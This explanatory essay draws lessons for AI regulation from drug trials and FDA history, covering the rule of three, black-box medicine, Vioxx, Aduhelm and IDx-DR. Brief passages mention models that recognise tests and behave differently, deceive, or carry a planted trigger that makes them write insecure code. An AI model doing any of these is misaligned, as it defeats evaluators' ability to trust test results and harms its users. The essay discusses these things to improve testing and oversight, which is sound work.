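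The investigators could conclude that encainide and flecainide were killing patients, even though they didn't know how. If the drugs had no effect on survival, the same 78 patients would have died whichever treatment they received. Random assignment to two groups of nearly equal size would usually have put about 39 of them in each. It would have put 56 or more in the drug group, as happened in the trial, less than once in 10,000 times.

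That argument depends on patients having been assigned the drug at random, not on anything about ion channels or heart tissue. If doctors had chosen who got the drug, they might have given it to their sickest patients, and nobody could have told whether the drug or the illness caused the extra deaths.

But a trial measures only what its designers set out to measure. The arrhythmia trial measured the average effect on deaths, over about ten months, in one kind of patient. Regulators could run equally good trials of some AI products. For example, a hospital group could randomly give half its doctors a diagnostic assistant and compare the two groups' patient outcomes. Regulators would learn very little from such a trial about a disaster that might occur once in ten million uses, because both groups would almost certainly have none.

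### The rule of three

When a test turns up no failures at all, statisticians have a simple way to work out how much safety it has established. Let p be the chance of a failure on each trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

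None of Trautner and Noack's 100 patients died, but that result alone rules out only death rates above about 3 percent. Even a phase 3 trial in which none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect rules out only risks above about 1 in 1,000.

The problem is worse for AI models because people use them so much. The table shows how many times a model could still fail in a billion requests after a test that found no failures.

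| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A single failure among the tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If one failure would be a catastrophe, even the bottom row is not good enough. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion requests below 1 percent, the failure rate must be under 1 in 100 billion, and showing that would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

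Developers can run more tests than drug companies, since a computer can send a model millions of requests without putting a patient at risk. Marking the answers is harder, because a person who judged one a minute around the clock would need about 5,700 years to get through three billion. Another program can mark them, but then the bound covers only the failures that the program detects.

The calculation also makes three assumptions that are less likely to hold for AI than for drugs. The first is that the product stays the same. If the developer changes the model after testing, the count starts again, at least for whatever the change might have affected.

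The test cases must also represent real use. A drug trial can achieve this by recruiting people who resemble future patients. It is harder for AI systems because attackers search for requests that the developer did not test, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Finally, failures must be independent. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 requests made by rewording 30 basic questions. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is 1 in 10. Failures are also linked after release, because once someone publishes a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it and cause many failures at once.

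### London's case for accuracy over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that doctors often cannot explain what they do and argues that they should not demand more from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) responds to critics who wanted hospitals to prefer simple, understandable models even if they were somewhat less accurate. These critics compared a medical AI system to an expert, who should be able to give reasons.

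London replies that this standard suits structural engineering better than medicine. Engineers know the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone learned how it relieves pain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other diseases often relies on experience she cannot fully put into words, and another good doctor might decide differently.

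London adds that convincing explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and surrounding tissue from women with breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London thinks a blanket preference for simpler AI systems is "a lethal prejudice" if they miss more cancers than opaque ones.

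London wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as the FDA approves a drug for an indication. Before doctors rely on a system, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. His argument supports approving a frontier model for reading eye scans if it has passed a trial on eye scans, but that trial would not justify approving the model for its thousands of other uses.

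London's hardest example is a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than rival models but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Fewer of those patients died because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a slightly less accurate model that they could read and correct.

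London thinks the network correctly answered the question it had learned, which was who would die under normal care. The mistake would be to use it for a different question without testing it on that one. That is true, but researchers noticed the problem by reading the rules in a simpler model trained on the same kind of data. Testing the network on more hospital records would have confirmed its accuracy, because those records would have contained the same pattern. London's trial in real patients would have caught the error, but perhaps only after some people with asthma had died.

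In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman argues that the case against black boxes that act without a doctor is compelling, but that it does not extend to all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### What knowledge of mechanism adds

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that before doctors can say a treatment causes an effect, they normally need evidence that the effect is more common with the treatment and evidence that some mechanism connects the two. Lithium, an apparent counterexample, is compatible with the Russo-Williamson thesis if the second requirement means only good reason to think that a mechanism exists, which well-run trials can provide. On this reading, though, the thesis requires little more than London does.

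Knowing the details of a drug's mechanism matters most when doctors treat patients unlike those in the trial. After the arrhythmia trial, medical guidelines warned against flecainide for patients with many kinds of damaged or thickened hearts. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that the trial had enrolled only survivors of heart attacks, and nobody had tested the drug in most of the other groups. Treatment has also changed. Only 19 percent of the trial's patients had undergone angioplasty to open a blocked artery, according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, which attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply. If that explanation is right, the drug may be safe for patients who have neither. The trial cannot settle this for patients it did not include, and relaxing the warning could kill people again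 if the explanation is wrong.

Mechanism can also reveal a harm too rare for any trial to catch. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, occasionally caused a fatal heart rhythm. It also lengthened the QT interval, the part of the heartbeat during which the heart's main chambers contract and then reset electrically. Cardiologists measuring heart recordings by eye missed the change during development, and the drug eventually came off the US market (Pater, 2005, *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*). Regulators then began to watch the QT interval closely. A company can now measure it in a few dozen volunteers and learn of a danger that might kill one patient in many thousands. By the rule of three, looking for the deaths themselves would take tens of thousands of people.

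Even lithium was partly understood when it reached patients. The FDA label has sections on clinical pharmacology, which covers how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and on toxicology in animals. The kidneys clear lithium from the blood and handle it much as they handle sodium, so doctors can predict that it will build up in someone who has kidney disease or suddenly cuts out salt, even if no trial included such a patient. Knowing how lithium leaves the body prevents most of the poisonings, even though doctors don't know how it calms the mind.

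London is right that regulators should not demand a full explanation of how a drug works, but his examples do not show that partial knowledge is useless. They mostly concern doctors who took a plausible mechanism as proof that a treatment helped. In the terfenadine case, researchers used a mechanism to find out where a drug might do harm. A false alarm of that kind leads a company to run another study, which is less serious than the deaths that resulted when doctors wrongly assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats protected patients.

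### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity in the network that accompany a behaviour, such as giving an answer that the model internally represents as false. They can then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose a developer finds a pattern that appears when its model deceives people, suppresses it, and tells a regulator that this shows the model is now honest. Cardiologists had the same sort of evidence about extra heartbeats. The pattern might only accompany deception, or the model might also be able to deceive people without it. The regulator should ask whether the model actually deceives people less often in situations the developer did not use to find the pattern. Lithium research gives another reason for caution, because researchers who examine the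 brain with a new instrument nearly always find something, and the same will be true of a network with billions of weights.

A pattern in a model can be useful for monitoring before anyone fully understands it, as doctors used blood levels to monitor patients on lithium without knowing how the drug worked. If a reading tends to come before dangerous output, the developer can set an alarm for it while people use the model. The developer would first have to find the safe range by experiment, and recheck it whenever the model changes.

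Interpretability could help most with failures that ordinary testing would almost never trigger. For example, someone might tamper with a model's training so that it writes insecure code whenever a request contains a particular string of ten words. A billion ordinary requests would probably not include that string. A researcher who found the trigger inside the network could type it in and show the regulator the failure, giving it grounds to refuse approval that same day.

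If the researcher finds nothing, the regulator needs to know how often her method misses flaws. The researcher can measure this by having colleagues plant flaws in other models and counting how many she detects. If she finds all 30 planted flaws, her miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent by the rule of three, and that figure applies only to flaws like the ones her colleagues planted.

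## Vioxx and Aduhelm: when approval went wrong

In May 1999, the FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The trials behind the approval were too small and too short to establish that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a later trial showed the increased risk. In June 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, even though it knew how weak the evidence was and its outside experts had advised against approval. The maker abandoned the drug less than three years later.

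### The heart attacks in Merck's trials

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. Vioxx blocks mainly COX-2, so it was expected to give the same relief with fewer ulcers, and the FDA gave it a six-month priority review for that reason. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no increase in heart attacks or strokes, according to a senior FDA official's testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (Kweder, 2004).

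David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told the same committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004) that Study 090, which Merck ran before approval, had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose. Small studies often produce large ratios by chance, because one or two extra heart attacks can greatly change the result. Study 090 was still a reason to investigate further, and the original label did not mention heart attacks.

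Merck had shown only that doctors who looked into patients' stomachs with a camera found fewer ulcers in those taking Vioxx than in those taking ibuprofen. To find out whether Vioxx also prevented serious bleeding, the company ran a trial called VIGOR, which randomly assigned about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx group took 50 milligrams a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Twenty people in that group had heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group.

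The trial had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have been in pain and dropped out. The gap could therefore mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen, which makes blood less likely to clot, had prevented them. But to explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, an analysis that pooled the available studies, put the reduction at about 14 percent. That would have brought 20 heart attacks down to about 17, not four.

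The article on the VIGOR trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 gave percentages based on only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), by the journal's editors, states that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three for four and a half months before publication. None of those three patients had a medical reason to take aspirin for their heart, so leaving them out made it look as if the danger was limited to patients who should have been taking aspirin. The VIGOR authors replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date they had set in advance, although the cut-off for stomach problems was a month later.

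The FDA had the full count and made it public in 2001. In February 2001, its advisory committee recommended collecting more information about the heart risk. Meanwhile, Merck was marketing Vioxx aggressively and asking the FDA to approve it for rheumatoid arthritis, according to *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021). In April 2002, almost two years after Merck submitted VIGOR, the agency approved the new use and added the heart attack findings to the label. Graham complained that the agency left the findings out of the "Warnings" section and that doctors prescribed the high dose as often as before.

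Whether the FDA should have acted sooner depends partly on how one combines the trials. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* found that by the end of 2000, 52 of the 20,742 patients in trials had had heart attacks, and Vioxx multiplied the risk by 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). It concluded that Vioxx should have come off the market several years earlier. Other pooled analyses had found no significant difference in risk between Vioxx and either a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. Kweder told the Senate that studies of ordinary patients also had conflicting results, and that long trials against a placebo offered the best chance of an answer.

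Merck was running a placebo-controlled trial, called APPROVe, to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 people took either 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo daily for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on placebo, and the risk per year of treatment was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx. There were 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and nine in the placebo group. Naproxen could not explain this result, because nobody in the comparison group was assigned to take it. The trial's safety board recommended stopping about two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx.

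### Why the approval trials missed it

People in the APPROVe placebo group had about 2.7 heart attacks for every 1,000 years of treatment. If the 5,000 patients in the approval trials had the same underlying risk and took Vioxx for three months each, three or four of them would have had heart attacks even if the drug had no effect. If Vioxx doubled the risk, about seven would have had heart attacks, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

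By a standard formula, researchers need about 65 heart attacks across a trial's two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled risk. At the rates above, they would have to follow 16,000 people for a year to see that many. APPROVe needed fewer people partly because its researchers counted strokes and other clotting problems as well as heart attacks, which gave them 72 cases.

Bresalier and colleagues found that the risks in the two groups separated only after 18 months. If that is right, no short trial, however large, could have revealed the danger. But they noticed the delay after seeing the results, and VIGOR found a difference in risk with an average of about eight months of treatment, although at a higher dose. The pooled analysis also found little sign that the relative risk depended on a trial's length. The delay may have been a chance pattern in one trial, in which case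 people who took Vioxx for only a few months were also in danger.

### Why doctors did not report it

The FDA also relies on doctors to report possible side effects, which works best when the problem is unusual. A doctor who sees several babies born with missing limbs will look for a cause, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis looks like bad luck, even if she recently started a new painkiller. If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, it causes only about half of the heart attacks among its users, and doctors can't tell which ones.

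Regulators look for patterns by comparing the number of reports for each combination of drug and illness with the number they would expect. If 1 percent of all reports mention a heart attack, a drug with 1,000 reports should have about ten that do. Many more than ten is a reason to investigate. Regulators use this method because they do not know how many people took the drug or how many fell ill without anyone filing a report.

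*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to the World Health Organization's database of side effects. Vioxx crossed the threshold for heart attacks only in the last quarter of 2004, when it was already coming off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx. About 93 percent of these heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but doctors, patients and companies reported them only after the publicity. The search terms didn't include plain "myocardial infarction", the usual medical name for a heart attack, so the researchers may have missed some early reports.

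Researchers searched the medical records of about 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, people were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the usual rate while taking Vioxx. Hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so the count did not depend on doctors linking them to Vioxx. However, the researchers did not adjust for the possibility that people who took Vioxx were already less healthy, and by 2003 the estimate had settled at around twice the usual rate.

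A British study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about timing by applying two methods to family doctors' records. The first method compared patients who had heart attacks, strokes or heart failure with similar patients who did not. Current users of Vioxx had an 18 percent higher risk than past users, and the link became statistically clear after the drug had been on the market for three years. The second method compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient. The increase in risk was 83 percent, and the link was clear after two years.

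Comparing patients with themselves controls for differences such as genes and long-term smoking. But Vioxx was becoming more popular, and the three months before the event always came after the comparison periods, so patients would have been more likely to be taking it in those three months even if it were harmless. That could explain some of the difference between 18 and 83 percent, and it makes the two-year figure less certain.

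Both studies also had the advantage of starting with a specific risk to look for. A regulator screening 1,000 harmless combinations of drug and illness, with the usual 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, would have to investigate about 25 of them. Records could have given the FDA a good reason to order a proper trial in 2001, but they would probably not have settled the argument about Vioxx.

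### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham spent nearly three years studying Vioxx with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California. From that study, he estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When he used the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe instead, his estimate rose to between 88,000 and 139,000 cases, and he thought 30 to 40 percent of those people had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the estimates at the hearing.

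The range is wide mostly because it depends on which estimate of Vioxx's risk is used. Kaiser's patients took Vioxx in ordinary life, and Graham compared them with people taking Celebrex, another COX-2 drug. If Celebrex also causes some heart attacks, the comparison understates the harm. The trials measured risk more reliably, but their patients may have differed from the people who took Vioxx outside trials, and VIGOR used a high dose.

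Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a far higher figure, potentially 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, which comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. The true number is almost certainly much lower, because patients in APPROVe took Vioxx for more than two years on average, while many of the 80 million took it for a few weeks after an injury or operation. But even Graham's lowest estimate is many times larger than the number of Americans injured by thalidomide, because millions of people took Vioxx and heart attacks are common.

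### The powers Congress added in 2007

Graham blamed the way the FDA was organised. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, and to act, its staff had to admit that their earlier decision might have been wrong. Graham's office could only try to persuade them. He testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose, and that one called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal. Kweder said that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

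He also objected to the FDA's standard of proof. Before approval, a company has to show with 95 percent confidence that its drug works. After approval, he said, the agency treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95 percent confidence that it was not. He compared this to calling a gun unloaded because only 90 of its 100 chambers held bullets.

The analogy is loose because a result that narrowly misses the 95 percent standard does not mean there is a 90 percent chance the drug is dangerous. But Graham was right that approval shifts the burden of proof. If the FDA becomes unsure about a drug already on sale, patients can still buy it. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring less proof for a warning than for a withdrawal.

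Until 2007, if a company refused to run a new study or change a drug's label, the FDA's main threat was to start withdrawing the drug. That year, Congress gave the agency the power to order studies and label changes, fine companies that refused, and restrict how drugs are distributed. For a drug that can cause birth defects, for example, the FDA can require doctors and pharmacies to register and patients to have a negative pregnancy test before each prescription. This allows it to approve useful drugs that would be too dangerous to sell without such restrictions.

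The law also required the FDA to build the monitoring system that became Sentinel. Participating insurers and health groups keep their own records. The FDA sends them a question, such as how many people had a stroke within three months of starting a drug, and they return the totals. By 2016, Sentinel covered 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues.

The new powers have worked less well than Congress hoped. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg followed up the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them. A company has little reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug in the meantime and a study may produce bad news. Restricted distribution has also been hard to assess. In 2013, the health department's inspector general reviewed 49 safety programmes for risky drugs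 and reported that the FDA had found only seven to be meeting all their goals.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA is much less able to act once a product is on the market. An AI regulator would probably have the same difficulty. If it approves a system on the developer's promise to investigate a risk after release, it should make the approval expire on a set date unless the developer has submitted the results.

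### Aduhelm's approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to give accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The arrangement grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients could not wait years for trials that counted deaths. The danger is that a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient, as happened with the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

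People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Aduhelm, an antibody made by Biogen, removes them. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 people in each. In March 2019, the company stopped both trials because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. Seven months later, after analysing more data, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

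In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than the placebo group on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, or 22 percent less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. Biogen attributed the difference to having raised the dose for some patients partway through, with more people in EMERGE receiving the full amount. That could be true, but the company came up with this explanation after seeing the results, as Merck had done with naproxen. A useless drug has about a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed in at least one of two trials, but only a 0.06 percent chance of appearing to succeed in both. Letting a company choose its better trial afterwards therefore removes most of the protection that a second trial provides.

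When the FDA's advisory committee met in November 2020, 10 of its 11 voting members said that EMERGE could not serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer had also argued against approval. Officials told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate. But in June 2021, the FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, a reason the committee had never voted on.

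Aduhelm had removed amyloid in both trials, including the one in which patients did not benefit. The FDA was therefore relying on a surrogate that had failed to predict the outcome in one of the two trials. About 40 percent of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, most of them without symptoms. The original label covered anyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested the drug only in people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

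Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Two House committees investigated and reported in December 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and jointly wrote the main briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency considered Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval in about three weeks. The investigators also criticised Biogen for pricing the drug at $56,000 a year.

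Few patients took Aduhelm. Several large hospitals refused to offer it, and Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, saying the decision would free money for other Alzheimer's drugs.

The FDA's reliance on amyloid looks somewhat more justified now than it did in 2021. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 percent in a trial of about 1,800 people, and the agency gave it full approval in 2023. Doctors still disagree about whether patients can notice a difference that small. Lecanemab's success does not show that Aduhelm worked, and that question will probably stay unanswered because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial.

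### What would have made the FDA more trustworthy

Drug companies pay fees that cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drug programme, so many people suspect that the agency works for the companies. The AI Now Institute is especially worried that the FDA has to submit its budgets to them, which gives them leverage. The deadlines that come with the fees may also do harm. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI auditor whose client can hire someone else next year would be under more direct pressure than the FDA.

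But fees do not fully explain either case. Officials at Medicare and at hospitals could reject Aduhelm partly because they had not spent two years working on it with Biogen. A tax-funded reviewer who had taken part in those 115 calls and emails might have become just as attached to the drug. Graham's complaint about Vioxx was also that people were defending their own earlier decision. Separating the staff who help a company design its tests from those who judge the results would address both problems, and so would letting safety staff act without the approval team's consent.

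Outside advisers were right about Aduhelm, and the FDA ignored them. They could not stop the approval, but their public vote made it hard for the agency to claim that experts supported its decision. That matters if, as Carpenter argues, the agency's power depends on its reputation. The FDA could have benefited from their advice without giving them a veto. For example, officials who overrule a committee could be required to explain why in writing before the decision takes effect, and to consult the committee again if their reason changes.

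The FDA published its reviews of Aduhelm, including its statistician's objections, so insurers and doctors could judge the evidence for themselves. Outsiders could not do this when the Vioxx trial VIGOR was first published, because the journal article left out three heart attacks. If a regulator publishes only its verdict, people have to take its judgement on trust, and one bad decision can make them doubt all the others.

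The FDA was worst at reversing its own approvals. Merck withdrew Vioxx and Biogen withdrew Aduhelm without an order from the FDA, which had originally given Biogen until 2030 to complete Aduhelm's confirmatory trial. The FDA did try to remove Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, but it was not withdrawn until 2023, about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. Congress now lets the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval, and has made withdrawal faster if the trial fails.

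### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the health department began cutting about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would remove duplicated administrative work and would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. Critics replied that reviewers depend on the staff who left, such as those who arranged meetings and travel for inspections. Robert Califf, who had run the agency until that January, wrote that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". Five people led the drug centre during 2025, and one of them, the veteran cancer regulator Richard Pazdur, retired about three weeks after taking the job.

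An agency can therefore be independent of companies and still depend on politicians. Replacing user fees with taxes would increase that dependence, because Congress could threaten the whole budget.

The agency also changed how it uses advisers. George Tidmarsh, who led the drug centre for part of 2025, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs because he thought the votes were unnecessary. Supporters of this view point out that meetings take months to prepare and the FDA does not have to follow the advice. Officials instead held panels on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and chose the speakers themselves. Medical societies complained that the antidepressant panel was unbalanced. A committee with fixed members is more useful to the public because officials cannot easily choose people who already agree with them.

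The FDA got better at publishing its reasons. In July 2025, it released more than 200 of the letters in which it had told companies why it would not yet approve their products, and in September it promised to publish new ones promptly. Companies had often described these letters selectively to investors. Tidmarsh argued that publishing them made committee votes less necessary. Publishing the letters does reveal more about rejections, but it would not have helped with Aduhelm, because the FDA approved that drug.

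The change in evidence standards is harder to judge. Vinay Prasad, one of the two officials who made a single trial the default in February 2026, had been a prominent critic of surrogate endpoints before he joined the agency. With this default, the FDA has to be firm with a company that runs two trials and wants to rely on the one that worked. A separate programme, announced in June 2025, promises decisions within one or two months for drugs that officials consider national priorities. Supporters want patients to get treatments sooner, but critics worry that officials will favour companies that please the government and that reviewers will have too little time to find problems.

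People who propose an FDA for AI are usually thinking of the agency's reputation from earlier decades. These changes show how quickly a government can alter the staff, advisers and standards behind that reputation without changing the law that requires approval.

### What an AI incident system could copy

In 2023, a US government advisory committee proposed an AI reporting system modelled on the FDA's, as Carpenter and Ezell note. Some of the FDA's rules would transfer easily. Drug companies have 15 days to report a side effect that is serious and missing from the label. Doctors and patients can also report problems, everyone uses the same list of medical terms, and the public can search the reports. An AI reporting system could have similar deadlines, an open reporting form and a shared list of failures.

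Such a system would be good at catching unusual events, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files, but much worse at catching a small increase in a common problem. If an AI model raised the share of programs with a security flaw from 10 to 12 percent, no individual programmer would notice, just as no individual doctor noticed the increase in heart attacks.

Drug regulators can consult medical records, but AI has no equivalent. A developer may keep a log of what its model wrote, but the log usually ends when the user closes the window, and it doesn't show whether she followed the advice or what happened to her. The people affected may not be the users. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organisation that buys an AI system from the people it uses the system on. Someone refused a loan may not know that the bank used AI, let alone which model, whereas a patient can read the name of a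 drug on the packet.

Regulators would also need to know how many people were exposed. Suppose users report 200 cases in which a model recommended a dangerous dose of medicine. If the model answered 2 million questions about doses, the reported rate is 1 in 10,000. If people report only a tenth of such cases, the real rate is 1 in 1,000. That assumption is not extreme, since Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported. Without the total number of questions, regulators can't calculate either rate or compare the danger of different models.

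In this respect, AI could be easier to monitor than drugs, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can count every request. A regulator could send the developer questions, as the FDA does through Sentinel, and the developer would search its logs and return totals without handing over private conversations. The regulator would have to check some of the searches, since the developer would be counting its own failures. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't see who is using it.

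Finally, Vioxx was the same substance in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of data. If 60 reports about an AI model are spread over six versions, there are an average of only ten for each, and combining them could hide a version that caused most of the problems. Each report would need to record the version, its standing instructions and the tools it could use. If developers also had to keep old versions, investigators could repeat the original request many times to see how often the failure recurred, which doctors could not do with a patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx.

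## Medical AI that the FDA already regulates: from IDx-DR to generative systems

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a doctor checking the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best before patients notice anything wrong, but many never have the regular eye examinations that would catch the disease in time. With IDx-DR, a nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result within minutes.

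### The trial behind IDx-DR

IDx, the system's maker, applied for a narrow intended use. Clinics could use it only on adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. They were not supposed to use it on pregnant patients or anyone with symptoms such as blurred vision. The software's output would be a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, unless the photographs were too poor to read.

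IDx also locked the algorithm before the trial, so the software did not learn from new patients. The trial results therefore applied to the product that clinics would buy.

Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded IDx, led the trial and published the results with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography photographed patients' eyes after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and graders at an independent centre in Wisconsin judged those images without seeing the software's results.

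The investigators set minimum targets in advance of 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test catches) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). They needed both because a test that referred everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

The software and the graders both produced results for 819 patients. The graders found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR caught 173 of those. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The investigators had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and after adjusting for this they reported a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. The sensitivity narrowly met its target of 85 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be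 below the target.

The FDA could judge these results without knowing how the network arrived at each answer. It also reviewed the company's analysis of what could go wrong, whether repeated photographs of a patient gave the same result, and whether clinic staff could use the system properly. The FDA did know something about the mechanism, because IDx had built separate detectors for known signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combined their outputs. Eye specialists look for the same signs, which is some reason to expect the system to work on patients outside the trial.

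Agreement with expert graders is still a surrogate for saving people's sight, but it is a better one than counting extra heartbeats was, because earlier randomised trials had shown that treating retinopathy prevents blindness. Patients benefit only if they are examined and then treated. In ACCESS, a randomised trial published in 2024, researchers divided 164 young people with diabetes into two groups. They offered one group an examination with the system at their diabetes clinic and referred the other to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the second.

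### Three routes to market

Under a 1976 law, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Devices in the highest-risk class, Class III, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, the route closest to drug approval. The company has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Most Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, go through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale.

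IDx-DR had no predicate, so IDx used the third route, De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA took about three months to authorize it. The agency also set requirements for future devices of the same type, including clinical performance data, user training and a protocol for deciding which changes could affect safety. Other companies could then use IDx-DR as a predicate, as Eyenuk did in 2020 for its rival system, EyeArt, after running its own trial.

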